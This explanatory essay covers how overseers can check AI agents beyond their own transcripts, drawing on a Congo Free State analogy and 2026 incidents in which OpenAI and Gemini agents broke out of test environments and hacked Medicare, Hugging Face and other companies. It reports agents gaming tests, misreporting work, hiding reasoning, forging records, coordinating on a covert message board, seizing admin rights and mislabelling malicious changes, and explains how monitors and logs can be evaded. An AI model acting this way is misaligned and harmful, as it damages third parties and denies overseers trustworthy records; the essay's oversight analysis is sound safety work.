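# Independent reporting channels for AI agents beyond their own transcripts

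## An agent's transcript and the outside witnesses that can check it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database. The main record of its work is the transcript, which lists in order the instructions it received, the reasoning it wrote, its tool calls and their results. Model developers, their customers and outside evaluators use transcripts to judge whether an agent did what it was asked to do. But a transcript is largely the agent's own account of its work. Independent reporting channels give an agent's overseers, the people responsible for what it does, other ways to learn about its conduct. The four most important are logs kept by other computer systems, separate AI models that read the agent's records, close human review of a sample of runs, and checks on the results themselves.

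### One ordinary run

Suppose an online shop's program charges some customers twice for delivery. An engineer asks an agent to fix the program, run its tests and report back. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that its operators intend it to stay inside, away from the shop's live systems.

The agent first asks to open the file that calculates the bill. That request and the text that comes back together make up a tool call. The model then writes a few lines of reasoning, concluding that two parts of the program both add the delivery charge and one of them should stop. The reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. The agent uses another tool call to change the file and another to run the tests, and the testing program returns a message that all fourteen passed. Finally, the agent tells the engineer that it has fixed the fault and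 the tests pass.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines the transcript as the complete record of a run and the outcome as the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent ends a run by telling a customer that their flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The parts of a transcript come from different sources and deserve different weight. The model wrote the chain of thought and the closing message, while the testing program produced the test result. The scaffolding is the code that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. An engineer who finds "all fourteen passed" in a tool result has better evidence than one who finds it only in the closing message, as long as the scaffolding recorded the full result and nothing interfered with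 the testing program.

### Omission, misdescription and alteration

Some events never enter the transcript. A testing program might print three thousand lines, and the scaffolding might pass only the first two hundred to the agent, leaving out a warning that the tests emptied a shared database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that an agent may be unable to observe all the logs from code it runs, and that a software agent may leave a bug in place because it never sees all the error messages. The agent's report can then be wrong even if it is sincere, to the extent that an agent can be sincere.

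A transcript can also leave out an agent's reasoning. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests, which made the cheating easy to spot. But they also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that heavy training pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalties for reasoning about cheating, can lead models to hide the behaviour. Even a complete transcript from such a model may give no sign of why it acted as it did.

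A more familiar problem is an agent misdescribing what it did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests* recounts a trial in which an agent lacked a proper tool for deleting email. It disabled its own email program, wiped its settings and declared the account reset, but the mailbox was untouched. Someone who read the commands above that declaration would probably have caught the error, because a false closing message often contradicts the tool results a few lines earlier. The problem would be harder to catch if the agent in the shop example rewrote the tests so that they no longer checked the delivery charge. Every tool result would then be accurate and the agent could truthfully say that the tests pass, but customers would still pay twice.

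Alteration is a change to the record itself, during the run or afterwards. An agent with enough access could replace the testing program with one that always prints a pass, or edit the file in which the scaffolding stores the transcript. An intruder or an employee of the developer could do the same. This has happened outside the laboratory exercise. After an intrusion by OpenAI agents in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found false tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Careful reading helps much less here than with misdescription, since a competent forgery need not contradict anything else in the transcript, so the overseer needs a record that whoever made the change could not reach.

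### The Congo Free State as a historical case

Governments had a version of this problem long before computers. Colonial officials worked months away from their superiors, who judged them by reports the officials wrote themselves. The Congo Free State is an unusually well-documented case because several outside witnesses, each with different knowledge, contradicted the official account. The comparison is only about how information travelled and implies nothing about the gravity of what agents do.

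King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory about 76 times the size of Belgium, from 1885 to 1908. Armed men forced its people to collect ivory and wild rubber for him. The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold’s Congo* reports that estimates of the deaths run into the millions, and that European newspapers had praised the king for more than a decade for his public works and generosity.

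The Congo government gave its official account in a note to the European powers in September 1903. The British government printed the note the following year in Casement (1904), *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, beside the findings of its own consul, Roger Casement. Congo officials conceded that crimes occurred, as in any colony, but wrote that the courts punished them. According to the note, the Congolese paid a labour tax that averaged no more than forty hours a month, and the state paid them for the work. The officials also argued from silence, saying that Catholic missionaries had never complained of a general system of cruelty and that Casement had not put his personal authority behind the accusations. They quoted a friendly letter he had written to the governor-general in 1901.

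Missionaries, mostly Protestants, had been complaining for years. J. B. Murphy, an American Baptist, described in *The Times* in November 1895 how soldiers laid severed hands in rows before an official, who counted them to make sure that nobody had wasted cartridges. A Swedish missionary named Sjöblom gave similar testimony at a public meeting in 1897. The Congo government denied it all, and a British minister defended the Free State in the House of Commons. The missionaries lived where the events took place, but each could speak only for a few stations, so a government could dismiss each story as an isolated case. Some missionaries also stayed silent. History Today's *Roger Casement’s Heart of Darkness* notes that some appeared to be tacit accomplices, which is a good reason to distrust the official argument that missionaries' silence meant there were no abuses.

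Shipping records supplied another kind of evidence. Edmund Dene Morel worked for Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line whose subsidiary held the monopoly on cargo to and from the Congo. On visits to Antwerp in the late 1890s, he watched ships arrive full of rubber and ivory and leave carrying mostly army officers, firearms and ammunition. "Nothing was going in to pay for what was coming out," he concluded, according to The Brussels Times. He also compared the ships' cargo manifests with the Congo government's statistics and found that the government had left out large quantities of rubber and ivory.

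The government's own totals were evidence against it. In the trade returns that Morel later printed for 1899 to 1902, exports came to about £7.4 million and imports to about £3.5 million. He calculated that about £2.6 million of the imports went to the administration, its soldiers and its hired labour, which left less than £0.9 million in goods to pay for all the exports. Morel inferred forced labour on a vast scale without having been to the Congo.

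The inference was strong but incomplete. The figures ruled out an ordinary trade in which Africans sold rubber at a fair price. By themselves, they did not rule out the government's explanation that the Congolese were paying a light labour tax, because nobody could tell from a wharf in Antwerp how heavy the burden was.

Consul Casement's journey partly filled that gap. He left Matadi, on the lower river, on 5 June 1903 and spent two and a half months on the Upper Congo, where he had travelled in 1887. He checked what he could by direct measurement. The government required one village of about forty men and their families to supply 400 loaves of cassava, some 1,250 pounds of food, every week. At nearby Bolobo he weighed a government loaf at 3 pounds 2 ounces and a loaf from the public market at 13 ounces; both fetched one brass rod. He estimated that an unfinished government pier there had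 used between 1,500 and 2,000 trees. The official note had described the work as paid, but everyone he asked told him that the men who cut and carried the trees had received nothing.

Casement also found faulty paperwork. Five government workmen showed him seven-year contracts that appeared to have been drawn up and signed at Boma, the capital, where the men told him they had never been. An acting inspector had cut the term to five years on three of the contracts, but his successor had struck out the change. The men had by then served almost the full seven years.

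Casement's report also shows how an inspector can separate what he knows from what people have told him. When refugees from Leopold's private domain described the violence they had fled, Casement at first could not believe them. He wrote down their statements, questioned other refugees elsewhere, and treated the account as confirmed only after he had heard it from several sources. He put the population of Bolobo at 7,000 or 8,000, down from 40,000 in earlier days, and that of Lukolela at under 600, down from 5,000 in 1887. Population counts can show that a town has emptied, but establishing why takes other evidence, and Casement gave sleeping sickness a prominent place among the causes.

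Casement's access was limited. He stayed near the usual routes, and until Bolobo he travelled as a guest on a trading company's steamer, which needed special permission from the Congo government to carry him. From there he had his own launch. But because he went in person, he heard a complaint that the official responsible would not have put in any report. A man on Lake Mantumba had lost his canoe to a local official. When Casement urged him to complain, the man pointed to the marks of a flogging and answered, "If I complained I should only get more of these."

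On 12 September 1903, the date of the government's note about the consul's silence, Casement was at Lukolela on his way back down the river. John Whitehead, the resident missionary, gave him copies of two letters he had already sent to the governor-general about the district's decline. Casement had no time to verify the letters, and said so when he printed them with his report. He added that Whitehead accepted full responsibility for their contents.

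**Publication** brought these findings to people with some power over the king. The British government laid the report before Parliament in February 1904. By 15 February a newspaper comment, *The Congo State* (1904), had quoted Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, calling the description "a grave indictment". Morel had left the shipping line in 1901 to campaign, and the more he published, the more documents missionaries and occasional insiders gave him. When the king's spokesmen denied that rubber agents held hostages, Morel printed the blank form on which a company half-owned by the king required its agents to list their hostages. Audiences at his campaign meetings saw some 60 photographs of life under Leopold's rule. The king gave up the colony to Belgium in 1908. The Brussels Times credits the publicity with ending some of the worst abuses, including the kidnapping of hostages, but forced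 labour and a high death rate continued for years.

### The counterparts, and where the comparison fails

The table pairs four kinds of evidence from the Congo with the channels that can check an agent's transcript. Morel's work appears twice because he read a carrier's records of each shipment and, separately, compared the totals with what an honest trade would have produced.

| Evidence in the Congo case | Channel for an AI agent | What the channel consists of |
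|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Environment-side logs | Records of an agent's effects, written by systems it acts on or through, such as a network gateway or another organisation's server |
| Resident missionaries | Monitor models | Separate runs of an AI model that read records of an agent's conduct and flag suspect behaviour |
| The consul's journey | Spot audits | Close examination by people of a sample of runs or records |
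| The count of goods in and out | Outcome verification | Comparison of the resulting state of the world with what the agent claimed or had to achieve |

In the shop example, the database server's log could show that the tests had emptied a table, even if the scaffolding cut the warning from the transcript. A monitor model could detect that the agent had rewritten the tests. An engineer on a spot audit could rerun the original tests and ask why the agent had changed them. Outcome verification would mean placing an order and checking the bill.

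The comparison holds best for the shipping records. Elder Dempster kept its manifests for its own business and had a lucrative contract with the Free State to protect, so it had no wish to expose anybody. The manifests became evidence because the Congo government did not write them and because one of the company's employees compared them with the official figures. A server log is in much the same position, since it can sit unread for months and is useful to an overseer only if someone looks at it.

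Spot audits also share a weakness with Casement's journey, since the auditor may depend on the audited party for access. For example, Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises from transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

Missionaries and monitor models are the weakest match. A missionary had an employer, an income and readers that the Free State did not control, and he could write to a newspaper in London. A monitor model may be a copy of the agent whose work it reads, with the same training and possibly the same blind spots. The same developer usually runs both, chooses what the monitor sees and receives its warnings. A monitor's great advantage over a mission station is that it can read every run, even while the run is still going on. But Murphy and Whitehead lived among the people they wrote about, while many monitors see only the transcript. If the scaffolding dropped the warning about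 the emptied database, such a monitor has no more chance of finding it than the engineer did.

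## What makes a second channel independent

A monitor model that reads only the transcript runs separately from the agent, yet nearly everything it knows about the run comes from the agent's own record. Running separately is different from being independent, and a channel can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Five tests bring out the differences:

- Source: does the content of the report pass through the agent?
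- Custody: can the agent alter the record?
- Interest: does the reporter gain from silence?
- Error: does the channel fail on the same cases as the channel it checks?
- Delivery: does the report reach anyone able to act on it?

### The five tests

The database server in the shop example passes the source test because it ran the command that emptied the table and would have logged the same line whatever the agent later told the engineer. The agent's closing message fails the test because the agent wrote it. Tool results are a mixed case, because the testing program writes them but the agent decides which tests to run. If the agent never runs the delivery test, there is no failed result to find.

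An agent may be able to change a record that it didn't create. If the testing program saves its results in a folder that the agent can edit, the results come from an independent source but are not in independent custody. Developers usually hold the records of their own agents, so a regulator should ask what the developer could change, just as the developer asks what the agent could change. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. This would give investigators far more information than today's voluntary incident databases, which usually lack chains of thought, but the developer would still have custody of the records.

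Conflicts of interest mostly affect reports from people and organisations, rather than automatic records such as server logs. (A monitor model might also be biased towards the agent it reads, which is the problem of collusion.) A company that reports its own agent's break-in risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has a reason to stay silent. Its report is still useful, but the admissions in it are more believable than the reassurances. If the company writes that its agent got into someone's server, that is probably true, but someone should check any claim that the agent took nothing.

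Channels can be independent in source, custody and interest and still miss the same things. If the database server logs only failed commands and the monitor looks only for error messages, both will miss a command that empties the table without an error, even though nobody has tampered with or withheld anything.

Delivery depends on the recipient, who must understand the warning and have the authority and time to act on it. The Congo shipping manifests had always passed the source and custody tests, but they didn't pass the delivery test until Morel read them.

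### A second source and a second reader

The source test distinguishes a second source, which supplies information that did not come through the agent, from a second reader, which re-examines information somebody already had. In the shop example, the database log is a second source. A monitor model that receives the transcript is a second reader, and so is an engineer who opens the same transcript a week later.

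OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, describes a separate monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions. It can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, such as a destructive change that the user did not ask for. OpenAI says that a flag means the actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The company still advises human approval for consequential actions.

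A second reader is still useful, because it can spot contradictions within the transcript and also check the transcript against what it already knows. If the shop's tests normally take forty seconds and a passing result arrived after one second, a monitor that knew the usual time could suspect a fake. But it would then already be drawing on a second source, because it learned the usual time outside the transcript.

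Adding more monitors that read the same transcript cannot supply information the transcript lacks. If someone has forged a tool result well, ten monitors will all read the same forgery, and their agreement will make it look better supported than it is.

### Four hard cases

Few real channels pass or fail every test. The table applies the tests to four that are difficult to classify.

| Channel | Source | Custody | Interest | Error | Delivery |
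|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file inside the agent's sandbox | Mostly passes | Fails | Passes | Misses effects outside the sandbox | Fails unless someone retrieves the file |
| Host log the agent cannot reach | Passes for some fields | Passes against the agent | Passes for the host, less clearly for its owner | Misses the purpose of an action | Depends on someone reading it |
| Monitor given network records | Passes for the network records only | Depends on who stores them | Uncertain | May share the agent's blind spots | Usually reaches only the developer |
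| Complaint from an affected company | Passes | Usually passes | Varies | Misses whatever the company fails to notice | Depends on whom the company tells |

A log file inside the sandbox is a second source until the agent edits it. An overseer can usually rely on an incriminating line in the file, because an agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself. A clean file is much weaker evidence of good behavior, because the agent may have deleted lines. If another machine copies each line as it appears, later edits to the file don't change the copies.

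The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs. An agent that cannot edit the host's log may still choose some of the words in it. For example, if the agent saves customers' addresses in a file called "test_results", the log correctly records that name, and a person skimming the file names sees nothing odd. The host supplied the file's time and size, but the agent supplied its name, so the source test has to apply to each field separately.

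A monitor that reads network records alongside the transcript has a second source of evidence, but the agent's account may influence how it interprets those records. For example, the network gateway might record a large transfer to an unfamiliar address, which the agent describes in the transcript as a routine backup. A monitor that reads both together may accept the explanation and not flag the transfer. The developer could have the monitor judge the network records before it sees the transcript, but false alarms would probably rise because many legitimate transfers look strange without an explanation.

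An affected company can base a complaint on records from its own servers, which the developer does not control. These records pass the custody test unless the agent gained enough access to alter them. They may show that somebody entered, when, and from which address. They seldom show what instructions the agent had, so investigators also need the transcript to establish whether it disobeyed them. The company's interests could bias its report in either direction, since it might exaggerate the damage to win compensation or keep quiet about its weak security.

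### How much a second flag adds

Two channels are independent, given the facts, if knowing one report does not change the chance of the other. Write V for a violation, and A and B for flags from the two channels. Then

P(B | A and V) = P(B | V),

and the same equation holds for clean runs. The words "given the facts" are necessary because any two competent channels will often agree. Both tend to flag violations, so a flag from one makes a flag from the other more likely as long as nobody knows what happened. The definition asks whether any connection remains once the truth about the run is fixed.

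Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of runs contain a violation, and that a channel flags 80% of violations and 2% of clean runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag 80 of the 100 with violations and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that a run contains a violation from 1% to 80 in 278, or about 29%. Most flags are still false alarms because clean runs are so much more common.

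Now add a second channel with the same rates and independent errors. Among the runs already flagged, it flags 64 of the 80 violations and about 4 of the 198 clean runs. The probability of a violation after two flags is

P(V | A and B) = (0.01 × 0.80²) / (0.01 × 0.80² + 0.99 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.94.

If the second channel only repeats the first, it flags the same 278 runs and the probability stays at 29%. An overseer who mistook the repetition for independent confirmation would put the probability at 94%.

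Most real pairs of channels probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the second channel still flags 64 of the 80 violations but also flags half of the first channel's false alarms, perhaps because both react to the same harmless clean-up script. Both channels would then flag 64 violations and 99 clean runs, so a run flagged by both would have about a 39% chance of being a violation. Most of the benefit of the second channel would be lost, even though the channels would disagree about half of the first channel's false alarms.

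An overseer who is reassured when neither channel flags a violation needs the channels to be independent just as much as one who acts when both do. One channel misses 20 of the 100 violations. An independent second channel would catch 16 of those and miss 4, while a channel that repeated the first would miss all 20.

Source, custody and interest help an overseer predict whether errors will coincide before anyone has measured how often they do. For example, a forged tool result can mislead every monitor that relies on that run's transcript. Delivery is not in the formula, but if a flag never reaches the overseer, their estimate stays at 1%.

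### Two disclosures in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Several other reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the intrusion on 18 July, which does not fit the tabled documents.

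OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* start at the intrusion. The email went to a public inbox for security tips that also received hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

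OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, since a developer that passed on every flag with a 29% chance of being right would send many false alarms. But Services Australia ran the server, which made it the obvious place to look for a second source, and the agency could not start looking until it knew of a possible problem. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

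The case also shows why the origin of a report matters. Services Australia confirmed the portal's vulnerability itself, but that did not show who had used it or what they had done. WBOI reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later, part of his account therefore depended on the company he was criticising. OpenAI's admission that its model had read program files and written a test file to the server was against its interest and so fairly credible. Its statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records needed more support. The portal's contents gave some support, since they were aggregate statistics and not individual medical records.

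OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing its own runs, acting as a second reader of the same records. The government's systems were a second source, but they raised no alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, and that Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it.

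Google's case raises the question of who needs to receive a report. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular tested a Gemini model in a hacking exercise against a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. The model guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and it entered two others with credentials it found in public repositories. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the intrusions to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

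Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, although its own test setup was at fault, which gave it some reason to stay quiet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) states that Google confirmed the three intrusions on Friday 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had not publicly disclosed them until the newspaper contacted it that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities.

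News of the incidents therefore reached the companies that had to secure their systems, but nobody else was told until a journalist asked. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incidents publicly because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. Both claims may well be true, but Google had an interest in them, and outside researchers could not test them while the incidents stayed private. The affected companies could perhaps check part of the story on their own servers.

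CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. On 16 September the company published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such cases. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare intrusion did not appear to be among the six, although OpenAI had known of it since August. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", which begins with an initial notice as soon as possible.

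The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome such a rule. The rule could specify when and to whom a developer must report, but the developer would still write the report from records it holds.

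## What transcripts and outside records showed in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Australian officials learned much of what they knew about the Medicare breach from OpenAI. There is better evidence about the intrusion a few weeks later at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers each studied records of the attack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 workers in the system that processes those datasets, collected credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

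The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on these 198 began to probe Artifactory for a way around the test. They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

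### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour weeks before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents found it and added their own. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is a systematic search of a network for ways into its machines. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

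Heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights and created an account for themselves. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its storage and started a clean replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had a new message board.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or understand its significance at the time. The June alert came from a network tool that did not depend on what the agents reported. The responders read the alert correctly, but their finding did not reach people who would act on it.

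Hugging Face discovered the attack separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, the automatic measurements and logs from its servers. The company detected the intrusion from several warning signs together. By 13 July it had locked the agents out. It knew that the attack had begun with a malicious dataset, that the intruder had taken credentials, and that an automated agent system had carried out the attack, but not which AI model powered the system. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

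OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe, though *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual API calls (requests to other programs) involving accounts and permissions, from roles associated with Artifactory. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. The agents that set off the alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the intrusion while investigating a separate attack.

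On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion on its systems. It had also found the same Organization 1 account, and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its own evidence.

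A shared credential is weak evidence by itself because several attackers can have the same leaked password. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to a system inside OpenAI. The storage account was a third match, and OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this on 21 July.

By then OpenAI had held the agents' transcripts for more than a week, and in many of them the agents discussed attacking Hugging Face by name. But the company had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs like these.

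### What Hugging Face could rebuild

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its figure of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions by the agents on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

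Nearly 5,000 of the actions therefore date from 9 and 10 July. OpenAI's table of events first shows an agent extracting data from inside a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Hugging Face's own logs could have contained only a fraction of what the agents did on the first two days, so the company needed another source.

Its source was a set of logs that the attacker had left on a code sandbox belonging to neither company. This was almost certainly the sandbox that the agents used as a staging post, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up. In a statement to Reuters that Willison reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

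From these logs, Hugging Face could learn about preparations that its own servers had not recorded, without having to ask OpenAI. But the logs were less independent of the agents. OpenAI's report describes agents gaining full control of the Modal customer's sandbox, so they could presumably have deleted or changed files there. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, so the true total may be higher. The surviving incriminating entries are still fairly credible. Hugging Face could also check the later steps against its own telemetry, because those steps reached its servers.

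Hugging Face could count the attackers' actions much more easily than the attackers themselves. A passage from its timeline, which skybrian reposts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, found that about 700 agents took part. Many of them shared credentials and sent their requests through the same sandbox, which would have made it hard for Hugging Face to tell them apart.

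### Testing the transcripts against the message board

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They relied on two collections of OpenAI's records. One contained about 1,300 transcripts with their chains of thought. The other was a copy of the part of Artifactory that the agents had used as their main message board.

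The copy held about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because the agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After grouping the fragments, the researchers counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. They estimated that entries they could not classify would bring the total above 70,000. Roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

Artifactory stored each message, and the author's transcript should contain the tool call that posted it. The researchers could therefore estimate how much was missing from their transcripts by trying to trace messages back to their authors. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had AI models search every transcript for the matching tool calls.

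The search found the exact tool call for 93 of the 100 sampled messages. For another six, it identified an agent in the collection as the author but could not find the action, and for one it found no author. Wijk and colleagues estimated from this that agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many were incomplete. With a sample of this size, the true share of messages with a matching tool call could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

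Many of the gaps in the transcripts came from container resets. A container is the closed software environment in which an agent works, and it sometimes reverted to an earlier state, erasing recent events from both the agent's memory and its transcript. Messages the agent had already posted survived because they were stored on another machine. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had been through such a reset, and its chain of thought mentioned messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. The researchers used a separate method, based on the timing of resets, to estimate that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board was lost this way.

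In three other cases, the message appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

An earlier round of the same test had given a much worse result. The researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their sample of messages included 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six, and a larger check of its own put coverage at roughly 30%. The company then searched for the message board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts that contained it, some of which the researchers already had. Without the board's messages to compare against, the researchers would have had no good way of knowing that the first collection was missing most of the attack.

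OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the test would miss any that attacked Hugging Face without ever visiting the board, because they would be absent from both collections. The agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside file-sharing services, although the researchers believe that this was a small minority of the traffic. Agents could have tampered with the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had regained administrator rights over the system that ran it. The researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

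The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had checked the date on the computer, and filled in the times between. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so the researchers could check the method. The table compares the researchers' account with the technical report for three steps in the attack.

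| Step (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40; two working credentials | 09:41; 14 valid credentials |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face worker, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The times agree closely, which is good evidence that the estimates work but not independent confirmation, because the researchers took some technical details from the companies' timelines and OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation. The credential counts may differ because of different counting methods, but neither account explains the difference.

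Nothing in the transcripts explains why many of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. They included every important coordinator of the attack that the researchers had identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. An agent cannot record why it was suddenly stopped, but the system that launched and stopped the runs might have logged the cause.

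### What the chains of thought added

Hugging Face had to infer why the agents attacked it. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company says it believes the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own." This was a sensible inference from the evidence on its servers, where agents had searched for private test data.

The agents' reasoning had a different emphasis. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that would grade them, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The model labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely,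 and they note that the two motives often overlapped.

The chains of thought also explain why the scorer mattered so much to the agents. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. (OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading transcripts.) They were therefore searching Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked. A server log can record which files an intruder opened, but an investigator could hardly have guessed from it that many of the intruders already had their answers.

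Reasoning is also the best evidence of whether an agent knew it was exceeding its instructions, because an agent that had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test could have left the same entries on the company's servers. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

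Some of the most informative transcript passages describe actions that agents considered but did not take. One agent had access to someone's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It posted the idea on the message board, where another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent dropped the plan, so no mail server would have a record of it. The researchers also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did.

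Agents sometimes entered false descriptions of their actions in Hugging Face's systems. One submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Hugging Face's records would have kept that label as written, but a reader of the transcript could compare it with the agent's preceding actions. The researchers judged the label deceptive.

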